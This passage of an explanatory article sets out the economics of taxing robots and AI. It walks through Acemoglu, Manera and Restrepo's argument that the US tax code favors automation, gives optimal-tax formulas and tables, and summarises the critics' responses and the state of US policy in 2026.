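Faster progress in robotics makes the tax higher at first but shorter-lived. In the run with rapidly falling robot prices, the first-decade rate rises to 5.7%, because older routine workers lose more. A decade later the rate is almost zero. Non-routine workers then earn 2.8 times as much as routine ones, but routine workers work less, so raising their hourly pay achieves less. Robots are also more productive by then, so discouraging firms from buying them does more economic harm. In the journal version of Thuemmel's paper, the policy instead moves from a subsidy to a tax as robots get cheaper, so economists don't agree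 that cheaper robots should lead to lower robot taxes.

### AI that competes with better-paid workers

These estimates concern machines that mostly replace routine workers. AI can also do cognitive work, which may reverse the argument for a tax. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) divide workers into cognitive and manual. They find that the government should tax traditional capital and subsidize AI as long as its problem is that cognitive workers might imitate manual ones. AI holds down cognitive pay relative to manual pay, which makes redistribution easier.

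The case for taxing AI arises later, if AI lowers cognitive pay so much that cognitive workers consider moving to manual jobs. Manual workers may then be the ones who would gain by earning less and being taxed like cognitive workers. More AI would then widen the pay gap that limits redistribution, much as robots do in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues.

The size of the tax also depends on how easily machines can replace people. In another calibration from 2026, which compares robot taxes with taxes on capital, labor income and consumption, the best robot tax is around zero unless robots and AI become much closer substitutes for workers than they are now.

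## Excessive automation when labor is taxed more than capital

The robot taxes discussed so far depend on pay gaps between groups of workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, leave these gaps out. Everyone in their model supplies the same kind of labor and belongs to the same household, so the government has nobody to redistribute to. Their goal is instead to raise employment. They argue that US taxes raise the cost of workers more than the cost of machines, so firms automate tasks that people could do at a lower cost to society.

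### How heavily the US taxes workers and machines

The effective tax rate on labor or capital is the share of its return that goes to taxes. For labor, Acemoglu and colleagues compare what a worker costs the employer with what the worker gets. They use a payroll tax of 15.3%, including both the employer's and the employee's halves, and an income tax of about 10%, the average for earners outside the top 5%. Benefits such as health insurance are untaxed, but workers value a dollar spent on them at only about 65 cents, so they count the other 35 cents as a tax. The total is about 25.5%. Including the welfare payments that people lose when they find work raises the rate to 33.5%.

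For capital, they compare a machine's return to the firm, after depreciation, with what the investors who financed it keep after tax. If the machine returns 5% a year and investors keep 4.5%, the effective tax rate is 10%. This rate depends on the corporate tax, investors' own taxes, and depreciation allowances, which are the deductions firms take for the cost of their equipment.

The timing of these deductions matters a lot. Suppose a company pays 21% tax on its profits and buys a machine for $100,000. If it deducts the whole price at once, it saves $21,000 in tax, so the machine costs it $79,000. It also keeps 79% of what the machine earns. Because the tax reduces the cost and the earnings in the same proportion, the rate of return is the same as with no corporate tax. If the company must instead spread the deduction evenly over ten years, the deductions are worth only about $80,000 today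 at 4.4% interest. They save about $16,700 in tax, so the machine costs $83,300. The company still keeps only 79% of the earnings, so its rate of return is lower than with no tax.

Companies that borrow to buy a machine can also deduct the interest. In 2018, corporations paid an average of 17.5% on their profits and bondholders paid about 16.8% on their interest. At those rates, the tax system slightly subsidizes a machine that is bought with debt and whose cost is deducted at once.

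The average effective tax on software and equipment, across all kinds of firms and financing, fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous depreciation allowances explain about half of the decline.

### The last task that firms automate

In the model, production consists of many tasks, each of which a worker or a machine can do. Firms automate every task up to the one where a worker and a machine cost the same, including taxes. Automating that last task saves them almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

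As in the payroll tax example, labor taxes make a worker cost the firm more than society gives up when that person works. Paying a worker more than the least they would accept has the same effect. This gap can arise from bargaining or from employers paying extra to motivate staff. Acemoglu and colleagues set it at 15% of the wage because most studies find that people who lose a job suffer lasting earnings losses of 5% to 25%.

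Suppose a worker costs the firm $100 for some task and a machine can do it for $99. At the tax rates of the 2010s, the worker takes home $74.50 but would have accepted 15% less, or about $63.30. Suppose also that $25 of the machine's cost is the return on capital, so the government collects $2.50 from it. If the firm buys the machine and the worker finds no other job, the gains and losses are:

| | Effect of automating the task |
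|---|---|
| Firm saves | +$1.00 |
| Worker loses $74.50 in pay but gains time worth $63.30 | −$11.20 |
| Government loses $25.50 in labor tax but gains $2.50 in capital tax | −$23.00 |
| Total | −$33.20 |

This is the worst case. The typical loss is smaller in the model because wages adjust and many displaced workers move to other tasks. But employment is still too low. If firms gave a few of these borderline tasks back to people, more people would have work and output would hardly fall.

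An automation tax, which applies only to capital in tasks that labor could also do, would do this. At the 10.15% rate that Acemoglu and colleagues calculate, firms automate a task only if that cuts its cost by more than 10.15%. The firm in the example would keep the worker, but it would still automate if a machine could do the task for $60.

A general tax on capital is less precise than a tax on automation, because it also falls on machines in tasks they do far better than people. A better excavator doesn't replace workers, since nobody digs foundations by hand anymore, and it creates more work for electricians by making foundations cheaper. The government may therefore want to tax automation while cutting other taxes on capital.

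### The optimal taxes

The formulas for the best taxes on capital and labor simplify to:

τk/(1 − τk) = m/εk

τl/(1 − τl) = m/εl − (1 − m)ρ

Here τk and τl are the tax rates on capital and labor, and εk and εl are the elasticities of their supply. ρ is the 15% gap between the wage and what workers would accept. m lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the government needs more revenue.

The government should tax labor or capital less, depending on which responds more strongly to taxes. It should cut the labor tax further because labor-market frictions already hold employment down.

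Acemoglu and colleagues set εk at 0.65 and εl at 0.7. The revenue the US collected in the 2010s then implies an m of about 0.236. For capital, 0.236/0.65 is 0.363, which gives a tax of 26.65%. For labor, the first term is 0.337 and the second subtracts 0.115, which gives a tax of 18.22%. Without the second term, the two rates would be almost the same.

| Journal version, 2020 | 2010s taxes | Optimal taxes | Automation tax only | Automation tax, new capital tax | Automation tax, new labor tax |
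|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor tax | 25.5% | 18.22% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.89% |
| Capital tax | 10% | 26.65% | 10% | 8.39% | 10% |
| Automation tax | 0 | 0 | 10.15% | 12.9% | 13.07% |
| Change in employment | – | +4.02% | +1.14% | +1.59% | +1.96% |
| Labor's share of income | 56.00% | 56.78% | 57.93% | 58.44% | 58.54% |
| Gain in welfare, as a share of consumption | – | 0.38% | 0.09% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

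Moving to the optimal taxes, which include no automation tax, raises employment by 4.02% and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. These taxes still discourage some work and some saving because the government needs revenue, but they do so in the right proportions, and the government would gain nothing by moving more tasks from machines to people. This is again the Diamond and Mirrlees result. As in Thuemmel's 2023 version, most of the gain comes from correcting ordinary taxes.

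The automation tax is useful only if something prevents that reform, such as a limit on how far the government can cut labor taxes. In that case, the tax raises employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, depending on which other taxes can change.

Labor's share of income is a poor guide to which policy is best. It rises more with any of the automation taxes than with the optimal taxes, although the optimal taxes increase welfare at least twice as much. One reason is that the optimal taxes include a higher tax on capital, which makes machines more expensive in tasks that firms automate anyway, so firms spend a larger share of their income on machines.

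In their draft for a March 2020 conference, Acemoglu and colleagues put the optimal labor tax at 9%, the optimal capital tax at 22% and the employment gain at 6.5%. The journal version replaced these figures.

### Are the rates and elasticities right?

The journal published the paper with comments by the economists Lawrence Katz and Eric Zwick. Zwick doubted the 10% rate for capital in the 2010s. Immediate deductions change when firms pay tax but not how much they deduct in total, so some of the tax revenue lost in one year is collected later. The calculation already accounts for some of this, because it values deductions according to when firms take them and divides tax revenue by profits after depreciation. Zwick still thought it fairly uncontroversial that taxes on capital had fallen.

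In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, questions whether the US taxes capital more lightly than labor. Watson cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that labor taxes were only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. But those estimates average over all kinds of capital, while a firm deciding whether to automate cares about the tax on its next machine. Watson also notes that immediate deduction reduces the tax on a break-even investment to zero, which supports the claim that machines get favorable treatment.

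The assumption about capital supply is more vulnerable. If people save much less when the government taxes the returns, a high capital tax does a lot of damage. Robert Hall, another economist at the conference, suggested that if the elasticity of capital supply were infinite, the best capital tax would be around 10%, which is what the US already had in the 2010s. Zwick cited elasticity estimates of 6 to 14, far above the 0.65 in the paper. The model in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), which also describes the US economy, gives only a small optimal tax on capital income.

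Acemoglu replied that an infinite elasticity is a very special case and that the best studies find values around 0.7, although he admitted the evidence is noisy. The estimates of 6 to 14 come from a temporary tax break, which encourages firms to buy equipment early, so they probably overstate the lasting response.

According to the formulas, the US taxes labor too heavily at the tax rates of the 2010s as long as the capital elasticity is below about 2.8. With capital taxed at 5%, the threshold rises to about 5.9. The conclusion that labor is taxed too heavily is therefore much more certain than the optimal capital tax rate of 26.65%.

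Katz and Zwick also questioned the labor-market friction. Katz noted that American workers have lost bargaining power, which should narrow the gap between wages and the lowest pay people would accept. Zwick observed that capital markets have frictions too. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the bias against labor remains even with no labor-market friction. If capital has a friction as large as labor's, the gains from reform fall by about half.

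### Would higher capital taxes hurt workers?

Watson argues that taxing machines would reduce investment, productivity and eventually wages. He cites a study of 17 countries that found robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked, but did some harm to low-skilled workers. The think tank ITIF (2026) also warns that higher taxes on capital income weaken the incentive to invest.

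The model's results are partly consistent with this. Under the optimal taxes, the capital stock is about 7% smaller than under the taxes of the 2010s, but output is 0.44% higher because more people work. The study of 17 countries measures the average effect of robots, which can be good even if automating the last few tasks brings little benefit.

In the model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01% and cost the government $162,851 per job. Cutting labor taxes by the same total amount would have raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per job. A larger capital tax cut combined with an automation tax would have cost $67,316 per job.

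Watson also says that immediate deduction only puts machines on a par with wages, but machines still owe no payroll tax.

Foreign competition is a harder problem, and the model leaves it out. Katz pointed to French evidence that automation increases employment in industries that compete internationally, where firms that fail to automate may lose their customers. An automation tax could therefore reduce employment in exporting industries even if it protects jobs elsewhere. Acemoglu did not answer this point in the published discussion.

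### Which machines count as automation?

Officials can apply the tax only if they know which task a machine does and whether a person could do it almost as cheaply. Katz noted that US tax law distinguishes buildings from equipment and software, but not machines that replace people from machines that help them. Two programs in the same tax category can have opposite effects on workers. The effect can also change over time. Self-driving trucks might at first replace drivers for a small saving, then make transport so cheap that new markets and new jobs appear.

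Companies would also relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. Zwick pointed to consultants who already help firms reclassify parts of buildings as equipment to deduct the cost sooner, and who have their own professional society and code of ethics. He was more confident that an automation tax would create work for accountants than that it would help other workers.

Taxing AI requires another distinction, because households and firms can buy the same AI service. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, say that good AI taxes must separate final services from productive investment.

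Acemoglu agreed that the practicalities of an automation tax needed more thought. If the tax proves unworkable, he would reduce the tax advantages of capital and cut payroll taxes instead. Those changes don't require a list of automation machines. Katz preferred wage subsidies and training for the workers most at risk.

### The case in 2026

The 2017 tax law let firms deduct the full cost of software and equipment at once. The full deduction applied through 2022 and began to shrink in 2023, but Congress restored it permanently in 2025, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). Zwick's concern about measuring a temporary tax break matters less now that the rule is permanent.

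The MIT Stone Center article gives today's tax rates as 25.5% for labor and 5% for software and equipment, which are estimates from the 2020 paper. It also repeats that the optimal taxes would raise employment by 4%, but that gain is measured from the 10% capital tax of the 2010s. Starting from a 5% capital tax, the same optimal rates would raise employment by about 3.5% and bring in 6.6% more revenue, which the government could use to cut labor taxes further.

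Ending immediate deduction would not be enough by itself to raise employment. In the model, raising the capital tax without cutting the labor tax reduces employment, so any gain in jobs depends on how the government uses the revenue. A large cut in labor taxes would be difficult because they supply two-thirds of federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026).

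Kleven and Zidar (2026), in *Automation and Optimal Taxation*, also analyze the question with a task-based model.

The 2020 paper also considers which technologies companies develop. Developers receive only part of the value their inventions create, so if past taxes have pushed research toward automation, developers may redirect too little of it elsewhere, even after the government corrects its taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest subsidizing technology that creates new tasks for people and temporarily discouraging research on automation. Costinot and Werning's 2018 draft, by contrast, gives no distributional reason to discourage invention.

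The automation tax is useful for as long as the government taxes labor too heavily compared with capital, so it has no natural end date.

Other efficiency arguments do give reasons for the tax to shrink. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) consider the sales that firms lose when laid-off workers spend less. Suppose a firm saves $70 by replacing a worker who earns $100, but the industry loses $35 in sales because the worker spends less. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm bears only $3.50 of the loss and its rivals bear $31.50. Firms therefore automate more than is good for their combined profits, which a tax of $31.50 per automated task would correct. If the revenue pays for retraining, displaced workers recover more of their income, so the lost sales and the tax both shrink. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, whose work Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss,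 argue that firms automate without considering the hardship of displaced workers who cannot borrow while they move to new jobs. This would justify slowing automation only until those workers have found jobs or can borrow, though another wave of layoffs would bring the problem back.
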